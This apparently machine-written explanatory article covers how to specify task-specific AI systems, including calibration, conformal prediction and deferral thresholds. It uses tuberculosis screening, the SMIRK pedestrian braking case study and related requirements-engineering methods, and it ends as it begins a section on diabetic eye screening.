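# Specifying what a task-specific AI system must be able to do, including calibrated confidence and deferral to people

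## What a capability specification contains

A capability specification states in writing what an AI system must be able to do, under which conditions, to what standard, and how people will test it. Engineers, hospitals and regulators write them for systems with one job, such as finding diabetic damage in retinal photographs, warning of sepsis, or braking a car for a pedestrian. The subject draws on requirements engineering (the branch of software engineering that defines what a system is for and how to tell whether it works), medical statistics, and research since the 1950s on classifiers that may decline to answer.

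A hospital that buys a screening system needs it to miss no more than a specified number of disease cases among the hospital's own patients, using the hospital's own cameras, and to refer cases it cannot judge to a doctor. Most discussion of AI capability is instead about making models generally stronger, which developers measure by scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), where a higher score is always better. Even the top score on every benchmark doesn't guarantee that a system will meet the hospital's requirement, and a fairly modest system can meet it. Once a system does, further capability is useful only to the extent that it reduces errors or saves doctors' time.

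AI safety researchers also use the word "specification" in a broader sense. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from the Georgetown University policy institute CSET, defines it as the task of conveying to a machine-learning system what its designers would like it to do, and likens the difficulty to that of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. Written requirements carry the same danger, because a system can satisfy every line and still do harm if something was left out.

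### The parts

A specification needs more than accuracy figures, because the same software can be fit for one use and unfit for another. Daniel Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, shows this with a stop-sign detector. Given 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a stop sign, the detector returns 400 images, and 190 of those contain one. It has found 95% of the signs (its recall, or sensitivity), but only 47.5% of the images it returns are right (its precision). This is good enough for collecting pictures to train another system, since people can look through 400 images instead of 1,000 and throw out the 210 wrong ones. The same detector would be unsafe in a self-driving car, because more than half of the stops would be for signs that do not exist, nobody would have time to check, and surprised drivers behind would run into the car.

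Berry concludes from this that a specification needs measures, acceptable values for them, their relative importance, and, where people vet the output, the time that vetting takes. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) also treats each requirement as a promise for which someone produces evidence, someone else verifies it, and a stated breach leads to a stated action, from recalibration up to suspension. Together with the research on deferral, these proposals give a specification seven parts. The right-hand column below gives an invented example for a system that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

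| Part | What it settles | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Task, users, people affected, setting | Sort adults at walk-in clinics into "clear" and "needs a laboratory test" |
| Operating conditions | Inputs and circumstances in which the system should work | Age 18 or over, frontal images, two named X-ray machines |
| Acceptance criteria | Thresholds fixed before testing | Of the patients with tuberculosis whom the system decides itself, it clears fewer than 5% |
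| Confidence output | The number the system reports, and how far one may trust it | A probability with each image; of patients given 10%, between 8% and 12% have the disease |
| Deferral rule | Which cases go to a person | Probability between 5% and 50%, or any image outside the operating conditions |
| Receiver | Who decides deferred cases, how fast, with what information | A radiologist, the same day, at most 60 cases a shift |
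| Monitoring | Who measures what after launch, and what stops the system | The clinic compares results with the laboratory's each month and suspends use if the miss rate passes its limit |

A deferral rule has to fit the time available to the people who receive the deferred cases, which is easy to overlook. A rule that sends 200 images a day to a radiologist who can read only 60 will not work.

An acceptance criterion also sets a minimum amount of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 5% of sick patients, a tester needs 59 sick patients if the system misses none of them, and more if it misses any. If one person in a hundred has the disease, finding 59 sick patients means screening about 5,900 people.

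Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a guide to 32 performance measures, object to criteria like "at least 90% sensitivity". They write that such a criterion can require very different cut-offs, depending on how common the disease is and how many false alarms the model gives. They would start by weighing harms. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Using its often-recommended cut-off of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient needs. Clinicians from different countries gave cut-offs between 5% and 40%, which shows how much judgement the choice involves. The objection seems right about how to choose a cut-off, but it has less force against using a minimum sensitivity to test a cut-off already chosen,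 since anyone with enough diagnosed cases can check whether the model meets it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Most deferral rules depend on the system's stated confidence, so a specification has to cover both the discrimination and the calibration of that number, since a system can be good at one and bad at the other. Discrimination is how well the system ranks positive cases above negative ones, regardless of the exact probabilities it assigns. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out to be positive.

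Consider 500 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and two invented systems:

| Patients | With the disease | System A states | System B states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 8% | 20% |
| 200 | 0 | 3% | 20% |
| 200 | 0 | 1% | 20% |

System A ranks every sick patient above every healthy one, so its AUROC is 1. But its probabilities add up to 16 expected cases when there are 100, and a clinic that treats patients with a predicted risk above 10% would treat nobody. System B gives every patient a 20% probability, which is perfectly calibrated because a fifth of them have the disease, but useless because it doesn't distinguish between them. The 2024 guide by Van Calster and colleagues uses the ADNEX model to illustrate System A's problem. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC the same, but clinicians following the model would then advise against extensive surgery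 even for women at extremely high risk.

Real models show milder versions of this. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison, on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom, of two models that predict cardiovascular disease within ten years. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration, while NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% risk cut-off, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A buyer who compared only ranking, as measured by AUROC, would have slightly preferred NICE Framingham, even though it would select almost twice as many men for treatment.

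Calibration also tends to worsen when a model is used in a new setting. The same article describes a model for coronary artery disease built on data from patients at 18 European and American centres. For patients in Innsbruck, its risk estimates were too high overall and too extreme at both ends until researchers refitted it to local data. Differences in how common a disease is, who gets referred and how clinics take measurements can all cause such errors. An acceptance criterion for calibration therefore means little unless testers check it in the setting where the system is intended to be used. Many studies don't check calibration at all. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that appraisals across medicine keep finding it to be the measure that machine-learning studies most often omit.

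### Measuring calibration

Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, or calibration plot. An analyst sorts the test cases by stated probability, divides them into groups (typically five or ten of equal size), and plots one point per group, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of cases that turned out positive on the vertical. With perfect calibration, the points lie on the diagonal. If they lie above it, the system understates risk. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, the curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal. There were 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied, although its AUROC was a good 0.91.

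A diagram does not fit easily into an acceptance criterion, so people boil it down to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). For each group, or "bin", take the gap between the observed share of positives $\bar{y}_b$ and the average stated probability $\bar{c}_b$, then average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of cases:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b|$$

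If each row of the table above is a bin, System A has an ECE of 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.20, while System B has a perfect ECE of 0 despite being useless. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this first among seven weaknesses of ECE: a useless classifier can get a perfect score. This weakness alone is reason enough to always specify a measure of discrimination alongside ECE.

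The ECE also depends on the bins. With the common choice of ten bins of equal width, all of System A's probabilities fall into the bin from 0 to 10%. The average stated probability there is 3.2%, the observed share is 20%, and the ECE drops to 0.168 although the system has not changed. The drop occurs because the understated risk of the sick patients and the overstated risk of the healthy ones partly cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that bins can conceal opposite errors in this way. The ECE is also insensitive to large relative errors on rare events. A system that states 0.1% where the truth is 1% is wrong by a factor of ten but adds almost nothing to the ECE.

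Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated system states 80% for each of 25 cases, the observed share will differ from 80% by about 6 percentage points on average through chance alone, and ECE counts that difference as error. The binned estimate is therefore above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model (*V-ECE*, 2026). This excess shrinks as the test set grows, so an ECE of 0.03 means something different on 500 cases than on 50,000. A criterion such as "ECE below 0.05" is therefore incomplete without the binning and the number of cases. For a usable curve, Van Calster and McLernon's group cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without. Kelly notes that many of these metrics have no accepted threshold, and suggests defining a breach as a statistically significant rise in calibration error over the level measured at deployment.

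A calibration curve can lie on the diagonal even if the probabilities are right only on average. Among patients given a 10% probability of disease, one in ten may have it, even though the true figure is 5% for younger patients and 15% for older ones. Statisticians call it "strong calibration" when the probabilities are right for every combination of patient characteristics, and they consider this unachievable. Testers can draw a separate diagram for each group that matters, as the 2024 guide does for women before and after menopause.

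### What conformal prediction guarantees

A system can also express its uncertainty as a set of possible answers: "benign or borderline", or "blood pressure will fall by 10 to 15 mmHg". Conformal prediction is a family of methods that attach a mathematical guarantee to such sets, whatever model lies underneath. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, set out the simple version, split conformal prediction:

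1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. On the rest, record how far each prediction lies from the truth.
3. Sort these distances. For a 95% guarantee and 999 held-out cases, take the 950th smallest (in general, the value at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the tolerated failure rate and n the number of held-out cases).
4. Around each new prediction, put a margin of that size on either side.

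The resulting interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee holds for any model and any shape of data, assuming only that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. Papers in this field call the share of intervals that contain the true value "coverage", but "containment rate" avoids confusion with the share of cases that a system decides itself, which is also called coverage.

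The 95% guarantee is attractive for a specification, but it is an average over everyone who might walk into the clinic. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's statements could meet it while being right for 0% of patients under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. If the under-25s are 4% of patients, a rate of 99% among the others is enough. The guarantee also averages over all the held-out samples that might have been drawn. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that an unusual sample can therefore lead to failure on nearly all future cases.

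Cleverer methods cannot remove the problem either. Without assumptions about the data, any method that guaranteed 95% coverage for each individual patient would have to produce intervals of infinite average length. Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to require 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the failures fell in one such subgroup, they would amount to at most 5% of it. The intervals become very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better.

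Guarantees are possible for groups that are named in advance. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives methods for providing them, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) supplies measures and software for checking how far a system falls short of the ideal of a guarantee for each individual. A specification should therefore name the groups, because a guarantee that names none does not protect any particular group.

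Deferral can also make a 95% guarantee misleading. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, the natural rule is for the system to decide when its set contains one answer and defer when it contains both. With a 95% guarantee, about 50 sets out of 1,000 patients will miss the truth. A set with both answers cannot miss, so all 50 misses fall among the cases the system decides. If it decides 600 cases, its error rate on them is 8.3%. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to give error guarantees for classifiers that may decline to answer.

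### Chow's rule

In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow published the classic answer to how confident a system should be before it decides a case itself. It requires only a comparison of two losses. Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right, *L* the loss from a wrong answer, and *d* the loss from deferral, meaning the person's time and the delay. A right answer causes no loss.

If the system decides, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it defers to a person who is never wrong, the cost is *d*. Deciding is the better choice when

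$$(1-p)L \le d, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge 1 - \frac{d}{L}.$$

With an error cost of 100 and a deferral cost of 5, the threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 95%. At 97% confidence, the expected cost of deciding is 3, which is less than the deferral cost of 5, so the system should decide. At 90%, the expected cost of deciding is 10, so it should defer. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a specification doesn't need to state the cost of a missed cancer in absolute units.

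People do make mistakes. If the person errs on a share *h* of the deferred cases, deferral costs *d* + *hL*, and the threshold becomes

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{d}{L} - h.$$

With *h* at 4%, deferral costs 5 + 4 = 9 and the threshold falls to 91%. *h* should be the person's error rate on deferred cases. These tend to be harder, so a radiologist who errs on 4% of ordinary images may err on 12% of deferred ones, which would lower the threshold to 83%. The formula also uses one value of *h* for all cases, whereas a system with learned deferral estimates from data which cases the person would handle better.

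So far all errors have carried the same penalty, but in medicine they rarely do. Comparing the expected penalty of each decision with that of deferral then gives two thresholds. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a missed disease, 10 for a false alarm and 5 for deferral to a flawless person, and let *q* be the probability of disease. Clearing the patient has an expected penalty of 100*q*, which is at most 5 when *q* is 5% or less. Flagging the patient has an expected penalty of 10(1 − *q*), which is at most 5 when *q* is 50% or more. The system defers to the person when *q* is between 5% and 50%, and the deferral rule in the tuberculosis example came from this calculation. Net benefit, a measure of whether a model improves decisions, also weighs missed cases against false alarms in this way, and scoring rules that reward abstention build a similar trade-off into tests of general-purpose models.

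*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a probability falls on. If the threshold is 80%, the system decides the case whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Errors in the stated probability matter only when they move a case across the threshold.

When they do, the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose that on some class of cases the system states 97% confidence but is right 90% of the time. Because 97% is above the 95% threshold, it decides them all. By its own figures this costs 3 per case, but it actually costs 10. Deferring to a flawless person would have cost 5, so the system wastes 5 per case, or 5,000 over a thousand cases. Deferring to the person who errs 4% of the time would have cost 9, so the waste is 1 per case. The system's output doesn't reveal the loss, because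 its confidence is high and no case reaches a human, so the loss can be found only by comparing the output with later outcomes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed more generally that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for the different classes as a partial remedy.

### Error against coverage

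Chow's rule settles a single case. To see what a threshold does to a whole service, testers draw the curve of error against coverage, where coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself. The recipe in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) is typical: rank the test cases by confidence, keep the most confident fraction, defer the rest, compute the error rate among those kept, and repeat for every fraction from a single case up to all of them. Here is an invented system that gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong when it decides everything, with the costs used above and a flawless person:

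| Coverage | Errors among decided cases | Error rate among decided cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 80% | 40 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 2% | 3,500 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.5% | 4,100 |

The first 200 deferrals remove 60 errors, the next 300 remove 30, and the 300 after that only 9. The curve generally flattens like this. Chow showed that under the optimal rule its slope equals the rejection threshold, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates this relation. At the best stopping point, one more deferral removes just enough expected error to justify it, which with these costs is 0.05 errors. Reducing coverage from 80% to 50% is therefore worthwhile, because it removes 0.1 errors per deferral. Reducing it further to 20% removes only 0.03 per deferral, which is too few to justify the extra deferrals even though the error rate still improves.

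An acceptance criterion that limits the "error rate" has to make clear which of two rates it means. At 80% coverage, the invented system is wrong on 5% of the cases it decides, which is 4% of all incoming cases. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call these the selective risk and the generalized risk. A patient who has just received an automatic result cares about the selective risk, while a manager needs the generalized risk to estimate how many undetected errors the service will produce.

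Researchers who compare methods often reduce the curve to the area under it. Traub and colleagues show that the usual version of this area gives too much weight to errors made at high confidence, so it can get worse when a system improves. Their replacement changed the ranking of methods on five of six data sets. But they also distinguish this kind of benchmarking from evaluating an application, which runs at one fixed threshold. A hospital will operate at a single point on the curve, where the system with the better area may well perform worse, so a specification should state that point.

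On the best possible curve, a system that is right on 90% of cases would defer exactly the 10% it gets wrong and make no errors at 90% coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real systems fall below this ideal and traces the shortfall to five sources: cases that are ambiguous for anyone, a model too weak for the task, confidence that ranks cases in the wrong order, too few test cases, and a remainder from imperfect training and changes in the data.

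Their most useful result for a specification is that recalibration, the standard repair for poor calibration, cannot make deferral more efficient if it keeps the stated probabilities in the same order. The same cases are deferred in the same sequence, so the curve does not change. In their experiments on a set of everyday images, temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, improved the ECE but left the gap to the ideal largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging reorders the cases. Recalibration is still worth doing, since without it Chow's threshold is in the wrong place.

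The curve also holds only for data like the test data. When Rabanser and Papernot corrupted the images, or tested a cancer detector on slides from a hospital not included in the training data, performance fell further below the ideal, and the cases left after abstaining were no longer the easy ones. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain why a confidence threshold offers little protection against such changes in the data. They distinguish ambiguous cases, which lie between two answers, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. Most classifiers learn only what separates one answer from another, so they can't detect unusual inputs and may give a confident answer to an image that is not an X-ray. Catching such inputs requires a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before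 it reaches the classifier. The deferral rule in the tuberculosis example therefore covers both probabilities in the uncertain range and images outside the operating conditions.

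## How requirements were derived for a pedestrian braking system

The tuberculosis example used invented entries, but in a real project someone has to turn "brake for pedestrians" into numbers that a tester can check. Companies rarely publish how they do this. One exception is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that Swedish researchers and engineering firms built in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe every step from the hazards to the test results. They also published the code, the images and the full safety case, which is the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

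When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds if both keep moving as they are, the system passes the latest camera image to a neural network called YOLOv5, which draws boxes around the pedestrians it recognises. If YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian, a second component, the "safety cage", checks whether the image resembles the training data. The car brakes, at full power, only if it does. The team kept the operating conditions as simple as possible: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed.

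The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Engineers first decide which part of the system the argument covers, then write safety requirements for the learned component. The next stages cover the component's data, training, independent testing and installation in the whole system. Each of the six stages ends in a written argument that cites evidence, and together they produce 34 documents. AMLAS prescribes which documents must exist, but engineers must work out the details for each system, including the thresholds.

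### From two hazards to numbers

The team began with a workshop on what could go wrong and settled on two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but controllable, since the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

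One system requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out missed pedestrians and the "only if" rules out unnecessary braking, so the team derived two requirements for the learned component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates that a collision is less than four seconds away, and it must reject false positives that don't resemble the training data. The team then quantified both requirements. The last two columns show the final test results.

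| Requirement | Source of the threshold | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy | Example in the AMLAS guidance | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | Earlier study by team members | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | Earlier study by team members | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | Study of pedestrian detection at crossings | 0.13% | 2.3% |

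The component must also locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process ten images a second. Its worst location error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds, about half the time allowed.

Borg and colleagues justify only two of these thresholds by the task itself. They took the four seconds from an earlier braking system and checked them against SMIRK's braking distances at different speeds. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in the requirements, although they don't give that as the reason. They also argue that processing more than ten images a second would hardly shorten the braking distance. At that rate, a car at top speed travels about 2 metres between images.

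The team adapted the other numbers from earlier work and confirmed that SMIRK could meet them. They may still not be strict enough, because nobody derived them from a tolerable number of collisions. They do agree with the hazard workshop, since they are much looser for misses, which the driver can make up for, than for false positives.

### Data requirements and the safety cage

The team derived twenty data requirements from the component requirements and used a matrix to record which data requirements serve which component requirements. Because the component must work at every distance up to 80 m, the images must show pedestrians from 10 to 100 m away. Because it must locate pedestrians precisely, the boxes that mark them in the training images may be at most 10% larger than necessary. The team also dropped the word "sufficient", which an earlier study had used in its data requirements,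 to make its own more specific.

Scripts then generated images of eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue, each walking or running through 616 combinations of speed, direction and distance. They also generated images of five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, crossing the road as non-pedestrian examples. The developers trained the detector on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. Engineers not involved in development ran the final tests on three other figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

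The safety cage relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder rebuilds objects badly when they are unlike those in its training images, so SMIRK treats an error above a fixed limit as a sign of an unfamiliar object. The team first gave it the whole camera image, but the background obscured the difference between a pedestrian and a cone, so they switched to the contents of the detector's box. It was still unreliable at close range, and they turned it off for objects nearer than 10 m.

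When the cage rejects an object, SMIRK doesn't brake, and instead leaves the decision to the driver. This is a form of deferral, but the driver has less than four seconds and gets no signal, because SMIRK has no user interface.

### What the tests found

The detector exceeded the limit on false positives without the cage. Adding the cage let SMIRK reject all the simple shapes and easily meet the limit, but the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927, out of about 87,000.

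The testers concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but it failed the fourth as written. That requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. The test used a limit of 3%, and the result was 2.3%. The excess matters because it means that misses cluster. If they had occurred at random, only about 0.4% of sequences would have failed.

Of the 2,762 misses that the cage added, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, who probably looked unfamiliar to a network trained on people in casual and business clothes. Calculating from the published counts, SMIRK missed him in about 9% of the images within 50 m, which is above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately only for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of 0.8%. If the requirements had applied the limits to each group, the tests would have revealed the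 high miss rate for the construction worker.

The percentages also depend on the mix of test images. Borg and colleagues count correct detections as a share of all images, including the 4% that contain no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored 96.3% on the first requirement. Of the images within 80 m that did contain a pedestrian, SMIRK with its cage got 98.0% right. The false-positive rate, in contrast, understates how often SMIRK mistakes other objects for people, because the large majority of the images it covers contain no such object.

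The team also ran the whole system through 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had barely begun to slow down when it hit the pedestrian. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m away and the car slowed from 11 to 3 m/s before the impact. Both drives still count as passes because the requirement is only that braking starts.

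### Assumptions, specification and requirement

A formula that the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published in 1997 helps to explain how a system can pass its tests and still hit someone:

$$D, S \models R$$

*R* is the requirement, stated in terms of the world, which here is that the car doesn't hit the pedestrian. *S* is the specification of what the machine does, such as starting to brake when a collision is less than four seconds away. *D* is the set of domain assumptions, which are facts about the world that the machine relies on but doesn't control. The formula means that whenever *D* and *S* both hold, *R* must hold too. In the two collisions, SMIRK did what *S* prescribes, but the pedestrians came into range too late for the car to stop, which violated an assumption that *D* has to include.

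Engineers can sometimes prove that ordinary code satisfies *S*. Berry points out that this is impossible for a learned component, because its training data become part of *S*, and *D* must then include the assumption that those data are true and representative. Engineers therefore have to use evidence to judge whether the formula holds.

Under *S*, the component may miss 7% of images, so it can't strictly guarantee braking "if and only if" a collision is imminent. Four seconds at ten images a second gives SMIRK about 40 chances to detect a pedestrian. A 7% miss rate is harmless if misses fall at random, because SMIRK will almost certainly detect the pedestrian in the next image. But if the misses all fall on the same people, SMIRK never detects 7% of pedestrians. The limit on five-image sequences is meant to distinguish these cases, so loosening it from 1% to 3% was a poor choice.

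*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a paper on how machine learning changes software development, therefore replaces the logical guarantee with a statistical one. A system passes based on its results on a sample, with a stated limit on the chance of accepting a system that should have failed. That chance is hard to state for SMIRK because the final test set has more than 200,000 images but shows only three people, so it is strong evidence about those three figures but weak evidence about pedestrians in general.

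### Using failures to find missing assumptions

SMIRK's team wrote down its operating conditions in advance. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the system fail in order to find unstated assumptions. Its framework, REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail), defines a failure as a situation within the intended conditions where *S* was not enough to secure *R*. Engineers group these failures, name the obstacle behind each group, and decide whether to change the system, the requirement or the stated assumptions.

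In the example, a car approaches a pedestrian, and the top goal is that the pedestrian can cross safely. This goal depends on a detector that always finds the pedestrian, a controller that always brakes when the detector does so, and the assumption that the pedestrian is visible. To test that assumption, a program generated scenarios that varied the pedestrian's size, clothes and direction, as well as the weather. It ran them in a simulator and favoured those that led to collisions, late braking or needless braking.

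The detector had the same design as SMIRK's but was trained on everyday photographs. It detected adults fairly reliably but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. In at least one case an adult's bright clothing led to late braking, and in moderate fog the detector again missed the children. Calling a pedestrian "visible" therefore assumes that the pedestrian is large enough in the image, stands out from the background, and isn't hidden by fog. Although SMIRK's training images included no children, it recognised its simulated child in 99% of images within 80 m. This was probably because its training and test images came from the same simulator, which made the assumption of representative data much easier to satisfy.

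Bennaceur and colleagues then compared repairs:

- **More data.** Further training on 1,000 images of children cut collisions in the failing scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather. Training on 50 failure examples changed almost nothing.
- **Different control logic.** The car braked gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell to 2 in 25 runs without any retraining.
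- **A larger network.** It was more accurate, but the car still braked too late at short distances, which they attribute to slower processing.
- **Clearer requirements.** They stated limits on visibility and promised graded braking when the detector is unsure.

The explanation for the larger network is hard to accept, since it needed only 1.6 milliseconds more per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time. The gentle braking also has a drawback, because a lower confidence threshold will generally produce more needless braking, which SMIRK's team judged to be the hazard drivers can do least about.

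The experiments were small, with as few as five runs per type of pedestrian in fog. They involved no stakeholders and no comparison with another method, so it is unknown whether REAL finds more missing assumptions than a competent tester would. REAL can also search only the scenarios its generator can express. These experiments included no dogs or pedestrians who fall over, for example, so they could not reveal assumptions about either.

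### Deriving requirements from aims or from abilities

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, start at the other end, with an organisation that wants to deploy an AI agent. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take an objective, a legal obligation or a serious risk, and state the outcome it requires.
2. Specify what the organisation must demonstrate before launch, restrict during operation and keep as evidence.
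3. Identify the technical capabilities this needs.
4. Give each one an acceptance criterion, a scope, an owner and a place in the system.
5. Compare these with what the organisation already has, and record each as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated.

They illustrate this with a fictional bank whose assistant explains bills and arranges payments. One risk is that a manipulated bill or a lost connection leads to a wrong payment, and they derive two tests from it. If the payee changes after the client has approved a payment, the system must reject the payment. If the connection times out after the bank has committed the money, the system must check what happened instead of paying again. They derive other criteria from the bank's objectives. Compared with the existing service, the quality of results must not fall, clients must need fewer interactions, and the cost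 per resolved request, including failed attempts, must not rise.

Every requirement derived in this way has a stated reason, unlike SMIRK's 93% figure. But the procedure depends on people thinking of the right risks, so a team that never considered construction workers would not have written a requirement about them. AI-GRACE and REAL therefore complement each other. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their method on a real deployment.

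A third approach describes tasks by the mental abilities they need. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, list 18 of them, including planning, working memory and spatial reasoning. They compare an AI system to a high jumper. An observer can predict how an athlete will do at three metres from the fact that she can clear two, but not from the fact that she cleared 85% of her past jumps. They had AI models rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each ability some 19,500 benchmark questions require, and used the answers of six AI systems to estimate each system's level of each ability. The final profiles have only eight dimensions because the raters disagreed too much about two abilities and many of the others tended to occur together.

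To measure the demands of work, Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees to pick the five most important activities in their jobs and to divide 100 points among the five abilities that matter most for each activity. The points measure how important an ability is, but not what level of it the job needs. Suppose a job draws equally on two abilities and needs a level of at least 10 in both. The method combines levels with a geometric mean, so a system with levels of 20 and 20 and a system with levels of 100 and 4 both score 20, although the second can't do the job. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test for a required level, because having employees rate individual tasks would take too long. They offer the scores as a way to choose candidates for a pilot.

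The profiles have two further problems as a basis for a specification. First, most activities relied on much the same core of planning, memory and language, so the profiles do little to distinguish one task from another. Second, the points come from employees, who know what their work demands of a person. Prunty and colleagues intend the points to apply to any agent, but a machine may do the same work by other means. SMIRK, for instance, uses radar to estimate when it will hit something, so it needs no human sense of distance.

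### Tasks without a complete specification

Berry's more basic objection is that nobody can write a rule that picks out all images containing stop signs and no others, even though "Return only images that contain stop signs" describes the task. The same is true of recognising a pedestrian. In practice, SMIRK defines a pedestrian by a catalogue of eight figures, and real roads have people who resemble none of them. If there is no complete specification, it is unclear what it would mean for a system to satisfy one.

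Berry proposes basing the requirements on measured human performance. Several experts label the same images, and their joint labels serve as the truth. Each expert's own labels are then scored against the joint labels to measure human recall and precision. The system has to match or beat the human average on both. Berry guesses that people reach about 99% for stop signs, but he notes that someone still needs to measure it.

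This reply is workable because it replaces a definition that nobody can write with a repeatable measurement. It also gives a reason for the thresholds, whereas most of SMIRK's thresholds have none. But Berry then concludes that a car whose detector matches the human figures will have no more accidents than a human driver, which doesn't follow. Someone who misses a sign in one picture will often notice it a moment later, while a detector may reject the same construction worker in image after image. Equal error rates can therefore lead to very different numbers of accidents, so testers should compare people and machines on whole encounters and on each group of pedestrians.

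The average driver is also the wrong standard for a system like SMIRK, because the driver is still there and emergency braking helps only when he or she has failed to react. A driver looking at a phone may miss a pedestrian who is easy to detect, but when a driver can't see a pedestrian through fog, the system probably can't detect the pedestrian either. The requirement should specify how often the system succeeds in situations where drivers fail, which experts can't determine by labelling still images.

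## Diabetic eye screening with no doctor reading the image

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Early treatment prevents much of this blindness, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations for everyone with diabetes. But fewer than half of American patients have them as often as recommended.

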